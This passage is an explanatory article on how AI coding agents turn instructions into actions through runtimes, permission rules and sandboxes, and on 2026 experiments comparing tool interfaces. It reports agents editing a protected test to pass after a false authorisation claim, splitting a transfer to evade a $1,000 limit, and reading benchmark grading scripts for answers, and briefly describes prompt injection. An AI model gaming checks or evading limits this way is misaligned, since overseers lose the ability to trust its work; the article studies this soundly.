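# What an AI agent's tool instructions permit: differences between runtimes, allowlists and sandboxes

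## What happens between an instruction and an action?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files, running programs and sending requests over a network. It relies on a language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file by itself, so an ordinary program passes text to it, carries out the operations it requests and feeds the results back. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes this program as a control loop around the model. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

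Engineers call the outer program a harness or a runtime. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven such programs and count everything except the model as part of the harness. They credit posts that Trivedy wrote for LangChain, a maker of software for building agents, with popularising the equation that now stands for the idea. With the plainer of the two words, it reads:

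agent = model + runtime

"Runtime" does not yet have a standard meaning. In Cloudflare's *Harnesses*, it means a layer beneath the loop that handles startup and long-running jobs, while in the equation above it covers the whole program around the model.

The model receives the instruction, but the runtime carries out the action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the same point as a rule of thumb that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool.

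Suppose a programmer starts an agent on a software project and types "clear out the old build files, run the tests and install anything that is missing". Build files are what a compiler or packaging program generates from the source code. Tests are small programs that check whether the code works. The missing things are presumably packages, which are ready-made code that the project needs and someone has to download. A colleague who knew the project would understand the request easily. With an agent, the instruction passes through seven stages before it affects the disk, and each stage determines something that the programmer did not specify.

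### Seven stages

The runtime first assembles text for the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, combines the user's input with a larger set of instructions. Some come from the company that built the runtime, and some come from standing notes in the project, often in a file named AGENTS.md. Others may come from a skill file, named SKILL.md, which packages instructions, and often scripts, for use by different runtimes. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the runtime loads only each skill's name and description at startup and adds the full text once the agent activates the skill, so "run the tests" can bring in a page of procedure that the programmer has never seen.

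None of this necessarily specifies which folder to clear. The agent usually uses the directory where the programmer started it, since, as UT Austin teaches, that directory indicates which project to inspect and change. If the programmer starts the same agent one level higher, in a directory that holds six projects, "the old build files" may include those in all six.

Along with this text, the runtime gives the model its tool definitions. A tool is an operation that the runtime offers, such as reading a file or running a command. A definition typically consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. Tools can also come from developers other than the runtime's makers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard by which runtimes discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called servers. Model Context Protocol's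 *Architecture overview* describes how the runtime requests each server's list of tools, combines the lists into one registry and makes that registry available to the model. The standard does not specify how an application uses its model or manages the text that the model receives.

A shell tool can stand in for most of an agent's other tools. A shell is the program behind a terminal window; it reads a line of text as a command and starts the programs named in it. An agent with a shell tool can in principle do most of what its user could do by typing. A typed tool performs one defined operation with arguments that the runtime checks. Barbaste and colleagues found both extremes in use, from a research agent whose only tool is a shell to a commercial one with 43 typed tools.

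The programmer's phrase "clear out" does not say whether to *delete the files or move them to the trash*. If the model has only a shell, the obvious command on most systems erases files with no trash to recover them from. If the runtime also offers a tool called `move_to_trash`, the gentler reading is one call away. The person who chose the tools, perhaps months earlier and for some other purpose, has made one of the two readings easier than the other. (How strongly tools steer behaviour in practice is an empirical matter.)

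The model now produces a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. With a typed deletion tool, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": { "path": "build", "older_than_days": 30 }
}
```

The model made up the number 30. The programmer wrote only "old", but the tool requires a number of days, so the model had to choose one. It could as easily have chosen 7 or 90. The programmer may instead have meant files left over from a previous version of the software, in which case no number is right. Checking the call against the schema can reject a word where a number is required, but it can't distinguish a sensible number from a harmful one.

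A call is only text until the runtime parses it to work out which tool it names and whether the arguments fit the schema. Models sometimes produce malformed calls, and runtimes differ in how much they try to repair them. Among the systems that Barbaste and colleagues describe, Hermes, an open-source agent, converts a number written as quoted text into an actual number, which seems harmless. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, is stricter in a more dangerous case. When a length limit has cut the model's message short, Pi refuses to run any tool call in that message, because a parser can repair a truncated argument so that it passes every check but is still incomplete. In the clean-up, for example, a path that should have been `build/cache/2024` would still be valid if it were cut off after `build`. The programmer didn't specify whether the runtime should guess at a damaged request or drop it,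 and few people would think to.

If the call parses, the runtime checks it against a policy. A policy is a set of permission rules, each of which allows a kind of tool call, refuses it or refers it to someone for approval. The policy also includes the order in which the rules apply and a default for calls that match none of them. An allowlist names what the agent may do, reach or run without asking, and the default determines what happens to everything else. Under default deny, the runtime refuses whatever no rule allows. A denylist names what the runtime refuses and lets everything else through. When the policy refers a call to someone, the runtime pauses with an approval prompt until a person, or sometimes a second model, accepts or refuses the action.

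UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* includes a short policy for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that uses all three outcomes. Commands that show the state of the project run without approval, a command that publishes changes always requires it, and the runtime blocks any command that begins by requesting administrator rights. A default mode covers all other commands.

Many projects offer more than one way to run their tests, and the choice of command can determine whether the agent needs permission. Suppose the allowlist contains `pytest`, a common testing program for Python, but the project's notes recommend `make test`, which sets up a database and then calls `pytest`. The first command runs at once. The second matches no rule, so the runtime applies its default and either prompts the programmer or refuses the command. The rule's author was probably thinking about safety, but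 the rule also makes it easier to run the tests without the database setup.

Then the operating system executes the command. One instruction can lead to several commands. In an example from UT Austin, a two-sentence request leads to six shell commands, each of them a process with its own output. The operating system applies the ordinary permissions of the account that started the agent. A sandbox, if there is one, adds limits, enforced outside the model, on the files, processes and network that a program can reach.

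Some tools run outside the programmer's machine. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, such as the shell and the text editor, whose code runs in the user's application, from server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's computers. An MCP server may also run on another company's platform. A sandbox around the local shell does not confine server tools or remotely hosted MCP servers.

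For the last part of the instruction, the operating system starts a package manager, which downloads and installs packages. The command usually includes the name of a package but not the source to download it from. The package manager gets the source from its own settings. It might be the public collection for that programming language or a company's private copy. The model may never have seen those settings, and the approval prompt, if there was one, may not have shown them.

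Finally, the runtime captures the command's output and exit status, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded, and adds both to the text for the model's next step. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors, where the request itself was at fault (for instance, it named a tool that does not exist), from tool execution errors, where the tool received the request but could not complete it. The runtime should pass the error message from a tool execution error to the model so that the model can adjust its arguments and try again.

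The example depends on this return path because nobody knew what was missing when the programmer typed the sentence. The tests run, one of them stops with a message that a certain module is absent, and the model learns from that message what to install. The model then emits another call, and the cycle repeats until it answers without calling a tool.

An agent that chooses its next step based on whatever text comes back is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that someone has written to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. This text can appear in a web page, a project file or the output of a command. Because it can also appear in a tool's description of itself, the Model Context Protocol requires runtimes to treat a server's notes about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

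### Meaning and permission

These stages involve two questions that people often merge: what the instruction means and what the agent may do. "How old" and "which folder" are questions about the instruction's meaning. Understanding the instruction, however clearly, doesn't settle whether the agent may delete anything in that folder, which is a question of permission.

An agent can interpret the programmer's instruction correctly and still be refused, for example if "install anything that is missing" required a download and the policy blocked network access. It can also misinterpret the instruction and be allowed to act. If the policy allows deletion inside `build`, and the only working copy of last month's release happens to be there, the call with its invented 30-day cutoff could delete that copy while satisfying every rule. The policy only checks the call against its rules and has no record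 of what the programmer meant.

A prompt is therefore an unreliable place to put a prohibition. The instruction "Do not delete release builds" changes the text that the model works from and probably makes the deletion less likely, but it does not stop a deletion call that the model emits anyway. Barbaste and colleagues found an example of what they call "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism" in OpenCode, an open-source runtime. The description of its editing tool warns the model that the tool will return an error if the agent has not read the file first, but the source code contains no such check.

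A skill file is a text file of instructions, but it can also contain what looks like a permission rule. Its optional `allowed-tools` field lets the skill's author list tools as approved in advance. According to Agent Skills, the field is experimental and support for it may vary between agents, so whether it grants any permission depends on the runtime that loads the skill.

### What the agent can touch, and when it must ask

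According to UT Austin, every permission system defines what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The limit on what it can touch is a boundary, which should hold even when the model is wrong about what it is doing. An approval rule determines which actions wait for a decision and which go ahead.

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the boundary and for approvals. The boundary can be read only, write within the project, or full access. Approvals can be required for anything outside a trusted set, left to the agent to request, or turned off. By default, the agent can write within the project and request approval, but the commands it runs have no network access. It can therefore clean up `build` without pausing, but it must ask before the installation, which needs the network. If the programmer turns approvals off and leaves the boundary unchanged, the installation fails because the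 agent cannot ask for network access. If the programmer turns approvals off and grants full access, neither setting stops the agent from deleting whatever the model guesses is "old".

In Claude Code, by contrast, permission rules set both approvals and boundaries, but only for tool calls. A rule that bars the file-reading tool from a folder of passwords stops that tool, but not a process started by the shell, which can open the folder itself. The remedy is a sandbox that the operating system enforces on the shell and everything it starts. UT Austin notes that this sandbox is off by default, so a user who has only written permission rules has approvals but only part of a boundary.

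Approval prompts and sandboxes limit different risks. A person who approves an installation command has little idea what the resulting processes will read or contact, and only a sandbox limits that. A sandbox around the project keeps the agent out of the neighbouring project's build folder however the model interprets "old", but it doesn't protect last month's release, which is inside the project. For such cases, the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, though it leaves the form of the prompt to each application. A person would probably approve a prompt that shows only "delete files in build?", even if the release would be deleted.

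## Does the same instruction lead to different actions when the tools differ?

The clean-up example suggested that a `move_to_trash` tool would make the gentler reading of "clear out" more likely. Testing such a claim takes a controlled experiment, in which one model gets the same task repeatedly and only the tool interface changes. The tool interface is everything the model is given about its tools, including their names, descriptions and error messages. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. None tested a trash tool, but the agents' actions and costs changed in all four experiments that varied the tools. The effect on success was much less consistent. It ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most of a model's successes, and a change that helped one model often hurt another.

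### The same operations in two notations

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, changed as little as possible. They gave six models the same operations in two notations. In the MCP version, the model makes an ordinary tool call. In the command-line version (CLI), it writes a command with flags. A search in an online shop looks like this in each:

```
{"name": "webshop__search", "arguments": {"query": "desk lamp"}}

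bench webshop search --query 'desk lamp'
```

The software translates both notations into the same internal action, then checks and runs that action with the same code. The command line here accepts only registered commands, unlike a real shell, so it doesn't let the model take any additional actions.

Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3 in four sizes, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model attempted 334 tasks in both notations, for a total of 2,004 pairs of runs. The tasks were 134 household chores in a text game, 100 shopping tasks and 100 science exercises. Both runs in a pair used the same model, starting state, public information, generation settings and step budget.

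The CLI did better than MCP in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP did better in the other eight. Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of the household chores with the CLI, 20.1% with MCP and 62.7% with the game's original notation. In the shop, the same model scored 64.4 out of 100 with MCP and 59.5 with the CLI. The larger Qwen3-32B did better with MCP than with the CLI on the household chores.

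Token use varied in the same way. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Qwen3-14B used about 55,000 more tokens per household chore with MCP than with the CLI, but 35,000 fewer per shopping task.

Some of these gaps arise because the model selects the same action in both notations but sometimes fails to write it correctly. But when Shi and colleagues looked only at responses that translated into a valid action, Qwen3-14B still chose differently. In the shop, MCP shifted six percentage points of its actions from searching to clicking. Overall, 94.3% of the paired runs diverged at some step, usually early, and most often because the model had picked a different action.

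### A shell or a list of typed tools

Agent builders are more likely to be choosing between a shell and a catalogue of typed tools, which differ in what they let the agent do as well as in notation. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared five interfaces using two models, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model, task text, base prompt and stopping rules stayed the same across interfaces.

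The first interface offered only typed tools, the second only bash (a widely used shell), and the third both. In the fourth, the agent had bash and a permanent folder, with encouragement to save useful programs there for later tasks. In the fifth, called programmatic tool calling, the model wrote short Python programs that could call the typed tools in loops and combine their results, but could not affect the outside world in any other way.

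The tasks came from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, with chat, file storage and simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Average scores, in percent, were:

| Tool interface | Company, Opus-4.8 | Company, GPT-5.5 | Professional, Opus-4.8 | Professional, GPT-5.5 |
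|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Typed tools and bash | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Bash only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Bash and saved programs | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |

Bash alone scored higher than typed tools alone in every comparison, and it cost less. On the company tasks, Opus-4.8 cost an estimated $0.37 per task with bash and $1.20 with typed tools. Adding typed tools to bash changed what the agents did but made no detectable difference to the score. Among company tasks that used the shell, the median number of shell calls fell from 11 to 6 for Opus-4.8 and from 14 to 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus-4.8 also wrote 21 reusable programs on the company tasks and later reused 12 of them, again with no gain in score.

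The large gap on the company tasks may not be due to notation alone, because the bash agents could also do more. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which cover the services that the tasks need but not everything the shell can reach. The fifth interface allows loops and combinations but is limited to what the catalogue can reach, and it did little better than plain typed tools. That suggests that the shell's advantage comes mostly from its reach, or from the models' experience with shells. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 65% of the program calls on the company tasks succeeded, against more than 90% of calls in the other interfaces, so an awkward program format could be hiding a real benefit from loops and combinations.

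Bash also doesn't suit every model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built their own runtime and switched between a set of eight tools, one of which was bash, and bash alone. They held the loop, the planning method and the handling of long histories fixed. Four models worked on 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python projects, and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The success rates, in percent, were:

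| Model | Bugs, all tools | Bugs, bash only | Terminal, all tools | Terminal, bash only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

With only bash, the smallest model lost more than half of its successes. The largest gained 3.6 points on the bug reports at less than half the cost, and Mistral's model did better on one benchmark and worse on the other. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and on the 89 terminal tasks only the smallest model's loss was statistically significant. The full tool set also had safeguards that bash lacked, such as a refusal to edit a file the agent had not read and an automatic check after each edit, so the two settings differed in more than the number or kind of tools.

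Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried harder to keep the agents' abilities equal. Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted 65 bug reports ten times with each of six interfaces, for 11,700 runs in total. The baseline was bash alone. One variant added "atomic" tools to bash for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files. Another replaced bash with Python. The researchers inspected 100 Python actions by hand and found that 97 matched something agents could already do in bash. Of the other three variants, one added a search tool that takes plain-language queries, and two each added a different note-taking tool.

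With abilities this close, each model's success rate stayed about the same across the six interfaces, but the agents worked differently. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 55 steps on average, down from 80, and the other two models also took far fewer. With plain-language search, all three models found more of the relevant files but also opened more irrelevant ones. The note-taking tools had almost no effect, apparently because the models wrote down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

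The three sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. Xu's agents always had a shell or an equivalent, and their success rates barely changed. Mak's agents succeeded less often when they had typed tools but no shell, while adding typed tools to a shell made little difference. Success seems to change when an agent loses a tool that its model depends on, which was the shell for Opus-4.8 and the typed tools for Nemotron-3 30B.

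### The same tools in a different runtime

Tools are only one part of a runtime. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rest matters by keeping the tools and tasks the same and changing the program around them. They ran five models, each in the runtime associated with its own family and again in a simpler, shared loop built with Inspect AI, a framework for evaluating models.

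The benchmark has 656 cases, and each configuration ran every case three times. In 86 cases the model only judges a proposed action. In the other 570 it works with tools, for instance to refund a duplicate charge. An automatic checker passes the agent in that example only if it first established that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and then used the right tool with the right arguments.

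Lin and colleagues report success separately for four groups of tool-using cases. Weighted by the number of cases in each group, the rates over all 570 come to these percentages:

| Model | Runtime of its own family | Success there | Success in the shared loop |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.7 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 57.9 | 53.5 |
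| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 62.1 | 59.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 28.6 | 35.4 |

Four models did somewhat better in their own family's runtime than in the shared loop, and GLM-5.2 did clearly worse. The effect of switching runtimes differed most between DeepSeek and GLM in cases that required several actions in a fixed order. In those cases, moving to the shared loop lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 65.2% to 56.8% and raised GLM's from 12.1% to 22.0%.

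Even DeepSeek did not always do better in its own runtime. When the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, it succeeded more often in the shared loop (56.0%) than in its own runtime (49.1%). A runtime combines many design choices, so we can't tell from these figures which of them caused the difference. The figures do show that no single ranking of runtimes holds for every model and task.

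### How much do two identical runs differ?

Qwen's two rates differ by only 16 cases out of 570. That could mean that 16 cases changed from success to failure, or that a hundred or more changed in each direction and almost cancelled out. Counting the individual cases whose outcomes differ between two runtimes means little without a baseline, because an agent's outcomes also vary between repeated runs in the same runtime.

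Suppose that every run succeeds independently with probability *p*. Two runs disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the other way round:

P(disagree) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.7, this is 0.42. A researcher who ran 570 such cases once in each of two identical runtimes should expect about 239 disagreements. Someone who already believed that the runtimes were different could mistake these disagreements for evidence.

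But real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the baseline. If 70% of the cases always succeed and 30% always fail, the average success rate is still 0.7, but two runs of the same case always have the same result. In general, the baseline is the average of 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the cases, where *pᵢ* is the chance of success on case *i*. You can't calculate these separate chances from the overall success rate, and the only way to find them is to repeat each case in the same runtime.

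Xu and colleagues did repeat their cases, and from the ten runs per bug report they estimated how likely it is that several runs would *all* succeed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with bash alone, the figure was 29.6% for five runs and 25.2% for nine. If the model either always or never solved each bug, the two figures would be equal. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the figure fell from 4.6% to 2.0%, so more than half of its apparently dependable successes weren't dependable over nine runs. (The drop understates the variation, since a bug that a model solves half the time contributes next to nothing to either figure.)

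The atomic tools also changed this variation. With them, Qwen3Coder-30B had a 10.6% chance of solving a bug in every one of five runs and a 9.4% chance in every one of nine. A baseline measured with one set of tools may therefore be wrong for another.

The steps the agents took varied even more than the outcomes. Xu and colleagues compared the search patterns that each model used early in repeated bash-only runs on the same bug, where only chance differed between runs. The average distance was between 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common.

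The 94.3% divergence between MCP and CLI shows that paired runs rarely stay together, but we can't tell how much of that comes from the notation, because Shi and colleagues give no matching figure for two runs through the *same* interface. That baseline is probably much lower than it would be under ordinary settings, since they set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. It may not be zero, however, because identical requests to a model server can still produce slightly different text, and one early difference is enough to separate two runs for good.

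They have better evidence from a second experiment. They saved 338 moments from the middle of tasks and collected eight new responses at each one under every combination of three factors: how the interface presents the tools, what format it requires for responses, and how it reports results. With this repetition, large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On the household chores, changing only the response format from MCP to CLI raised Qwen3-32B's rate of unusable responses by an average of 84 points. But in ordinary CLI runs of the same chores, only 5.7% of this model's attempts failed for any reason. The saved-moment test must have been unusually hard on the CLI format, so it shows that the format can matter but not how often it matters in normal use.

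Even without repeated runs, the direction of the score differences gives some evidence of whether they are due to chance. On the professional tasks, Mak and colleagues compared bash alone with bash plus typed tools in 960 pairs. The scores differed in 318 pairs. Bash alone scored higher in 169 and the combination in 149, a near-even split that chance would produce. On the company tasks, the scores for bash and for typed tools alone differed in 176 of 348 pairs. Bash scored higher in 161 of those, which chance would almost never produce.

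Fan and colleagues used a formal version of this reasoning, McNemar's test, which excludes the pairs that agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would predict. If the split is balanced, the interface might make no difference, or it might help with some tasks and hurt equally with others. Only repeated runs can distinguish these two explanations.

### Why would the tools change the choice?

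Habits from training are one plausible cause. When Fan and colleagues gave Nemotron-3 30B only bash for general work and instructed it to do everything through bash, it kept calling tools that weren't available. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues think the model fell back on patterns of tool use from its training. The calls it made fit that explanation, but nobody tested it by retraining the model. Such habits might also explain why four of Lin's five models did better in their own family's runtime, though GLM-5.2 would need a separate explanation.

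Another cause is granularity, meaning how much work one call does. A single Python program or shell line can find a file, edit it and run the tests. Atomic tools need several calls to do the same, and the model has to reread the whole task history for each one. This explains most of Python's savings in Xu's experiment. It also explains why the atomic tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's input tokens by 20%, since that model tended to combine operations in one shell command.

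Qwen3Coder-30B combined fewer operations and made more mistakes, so atomic tools suited it better. With them, its broken edits fell from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and its malformed commands almost disappeared. Calls aimed at the wrong file or directory nearly doubled, from 0.52 to 0.97, but Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the typed tools reported errors that the shell had let pass. A typed tool can stop the clean-up agent from writing a malformed delete command, but the agent must still work out which of six build folders the programmer meant.

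The form of the feedback also matters. In one of Shi's shopping tasks, the agent had to find a men's dress shirt. The MCP search worked, but in the CLI version the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text early and the command failed. The model then tried "mens". The MCP run bought a suitable shirt, while the CLI run reached its step limit. One example isn't enough to show that the apostrophe caused the different outcomes, but it fits a broader pattern. After failures in the shopping tasks, Qwen3-4B's next attempt was valid 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with the CLI.

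The timing of feedback may matter too. In bash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often rewrote the same file several times before running it. With Python, it tended to edit and run in one step, got the result sooner and wasted less work.

Shi and colleagues also tested a remedy for the retry problem. Normally, a model that receives an error can respond with a different action. In their procedure, the model first states an operation and its arguments, and the runtime holds these fixed while the model corrects only the notation. In the clean-up example, once the agent had chosen to delete `build/cache`, a quoting error couldn't lead it to delete `build` instead. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of interface and environment. Some of that gain may have other causes, because the procedure also lets the model choose again before its choice is fixed and sometimes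 adds a reminder about the task.

### A different route or a different effect

Most of these measurements concern the steps an agent takes. Two agents may read different files and still write the same correction, as Xu's mostly did. Plain-language search changed which files those agents read much more than it changed their final patches. In one of Shi's science tasks, the MCP and CLI runs used different descriptions to pick out an orange seed, which counted as a divergence even though both runs completed the task. For the clean-up, deleting `build` directly and running the project's own clean-up command may leave exactly the same files on the disk. Moving the folder to the trash has a different effect from erasing it, because the folder's files remain on the disk.

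Agents with the same score may have had different effects, because a benchmark checks only what its designers thought to check. Xu's agents passed if their patches passed hidden tests, whatever else they left on the machine. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found that some agents with a shell were taking answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Scores alone would have suggested that these agents had done the work. The researchers closed both routes before the runs they report.

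A lower score can also mislead, by making the outcome look worse than it was. Lin's checker fails an agent that refunds the correct charge without first confirming that it is a duplicate. The customer's account ends up in the same state as if the agent had checked, but the agent refunded the right charge partly by luck.

On Terminal-Bench, Fan and colleagues counted how often an agent writing to a file created or replaced the whole file instead of changing part of it. Depending on the model, the share was between 28% and 51% with the full tool set and between 57% and 76% with bash alone. Both methods can produce the same file, but an agent that replaces a whole file from an incomplete copy can lose lines that a small edit would have left alone. Fan and colleagues did not measure such losses. If the programmer's policy allows small edits but requires approval to overwrite a file, an agent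 with only a shell would probably trigger more approval prompts for the same instruction, provided that the runtime can recognise an overwrite inside a shell command.

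## Do different tools change whether an agent keeps to its limits?

An agent can get every test to pass and still delete a release build that the programmer told it to leave alone, so success rates don't show whether it kept to its limits. Two experiments from 2026 kept the model the same, changed its tools, and counted violations of a written rule. Both found more violations when the tools made acting possible or easier, but neither fully isolates the effect of the tools.

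### The same rule with and without a working tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models a simulated bank's policy. It capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned structuring, which means splitting a large payment into smaller ones to get under the limit.

Two models each received the same prompts in three set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and prohibited transfers went through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the software blocked prohibited transfers. There were five kinds of prompt, with 50 of each, for a total of 1,500 runs. One kind was a baseline with little pressure. The others described the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic first (complexity), claimed an administrator's override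 (authority) or described an emergency (utility).

The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both from 2024 or earlier. The text-only columns below give the percentage of replies that broke the policy in words. The other columns give the percentage of runs in which the model made or attempted a prohibited transfer.

| Kind of prompt | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
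|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Complexity | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Utility | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Only Llama complied perfectly without tools, although the abstract reports that both models did. In the emergency prompts, Mistral's compliance rate was the same with and without tools.

A bigger problem is that the text-only models had no way to make a transfer, so part of the contrast between 0% and 85% comes from comparing words with actions. Llama's written refusals were still a worryingly poor guide to what it would do with a tool. It refused in writing every time, but with the same prompts and the same rule it attempted a prohibited transfer in 63% of the baseline runs. The experiment used only one transfer tool, so it didn't test whether a different one would have helped. Llama may also tend to call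 whatever tool it has, and Yu and colleagues describe its behaviour as a bias towards action.

They also argue that blocking can hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. That is a good reason to log blocked calls, but their main example is weak. On the complexity prompts, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. The second figure comes from the set-up where the software blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the gap in the way they suggest. Half of the runs with tools used the other set-up, where no prohibited transfer could go through, and 41 is half of 82, so the gap may just reflect how many runs were in the denominator.

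One example shows why the wording of a limit matters even when software checks it. When asked to move $2,000, the model refused if it had no tools, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool that blocked nothing. A check on each call's amount would have accepted both transfers, because they broke the rule only when taken together.

Yu and colleagues designed the prompts as stress tests and expect violations to be rarer in ordinary use. They tested one kind of task, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent that edits files would behave.

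### An easier way to break the rule

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents working tools in every set-up and varied how easily they could break their instructions. The agents received seven software-repair tasks, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. Their instructions forbade any change to the test file. An agent could fix the bug and report the problem, or edit the test to get a pass.

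With typed tools, the agent could read and search files, run the tests and apply a patch, which is an exactly formatted description of the lines to change. With open tools, it had a shell, Python and a text editor. Both sets let the agent edit the protected test, but the open tools made this more convenient.

Zhang tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In some episodes, the models were given only an explanation of the contradiction. In others, they were also told that another agent had edited the test, with or without a penalty, or falsely told that a person in charge had authorised the edit. Sol edited the test only after the false claim, in 2 of 7 episodes with open tools and 0 of 7 with typed tools. Fable and Gemini made no edits with either set of tools, though only two of Gemini's valid episodes combined open tools with the false claim. In a third set-up, with typed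 tools and a differently worded prompt, Gemini edited the test in one of five episodes after the false claim, then restored it on the next turn.

Seven episodes can show very little. If the tools made no difference, and each of Sol's two edits was equally likely to happen with either set, both would happen with the open tools one time in four. Nor does 0 out of 7 show that the typed tools were safe. An agent that makes the edit one time in five would get through seven episodes without it with probability

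0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Standard 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 41% for the typed tools and 4% to 71% for the open tools, so the true rates could be the same or far apart.

Zhang also counted how often Sol treated the edit as a real option, whether or not it went ahead. It did so in 1 of 7 episodes with typed tools and 5 of 7 with open ones, a split that chance alone would produce in this direction about 5% of the time. Zhang thinks the tools affect whether the model acts once it is already considering the edit. But Sol also considered the edit more often with the open tools. When it did consider the edit, it went ahead in 0 of 1 cases with typed tools and 2 of 5 with open ones. These numbers are far too small to tell which step the tools affected.

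The set-ups also differed in other ways. The typed-tools episodes came from an earlier, archived run, and their prompt described the patch tool as being for permitted source edits only, which was another reminder of the rule. The open-tools prompt instead included a warning that restoring the test to an earlier version also counted as changing it. The open tools also let the agent do more, and in one episode Sol looked up the project's published fix over the network before editing the test. Because of these differences, Zhang claims only that the tools and the edits are associated, not that the tools caused the edits.

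### When the agent can't tell what it has done

An agent can also break a limit because its tools don't report the information the limit depends on. Suppose an agent must pay an invoice exactly once. It sends the payment and gets back a timeout. If the request never arrived, the agent should try again, but if the payment went through and only the reply was lost, trying again would pay the invoice twice. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so a better model may guess better but still can't tell whether the payment went through.

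Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity and defines it formally. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories of what has happened. Γ(*h*) is what the agent can observe of a history through its tool interface, and A(*h*) is the set of next actions that would be safe and consistent with the task's rules. The interface is ambiguous when

Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and A(*h*) ∩ A(*h′*) = ∅

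The two histories look identical to the agent, and no single action is safe after both. An agent that can stop and ask someone usually does have an action that is safe after both, so the problem is worst for an agent that has to finish alone.

The definition suggests two kinds of remedy. The tool can give the agent more information, for instance by letting it look up whether the payment exists. Or the tool can make the same next action safe after either history, which works even if the agent never learns which one occurred.

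An idempotent call does the latter, because making it twice has the same effect as making it once. A common method is to attach an identifier to the request:

```
pay(invoice=1047, amount=250, request_id="invoice-1047")
```

The server stores the identifier along with the payment. If the original request never arrived, the retry makes the payment. If it did, the server finds the stored identifier and returns the earlier result without paying again. This only works if the retry uses the same identifier, so it's probably better for the runtime to generate and keep the identifier than to rely on the model to repeat it.

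A conditional write goes through only if something the agent saw earlier is still true. In the clean-up it might look like this:

```
delete(path="build/cache", only_if_version=12)
```

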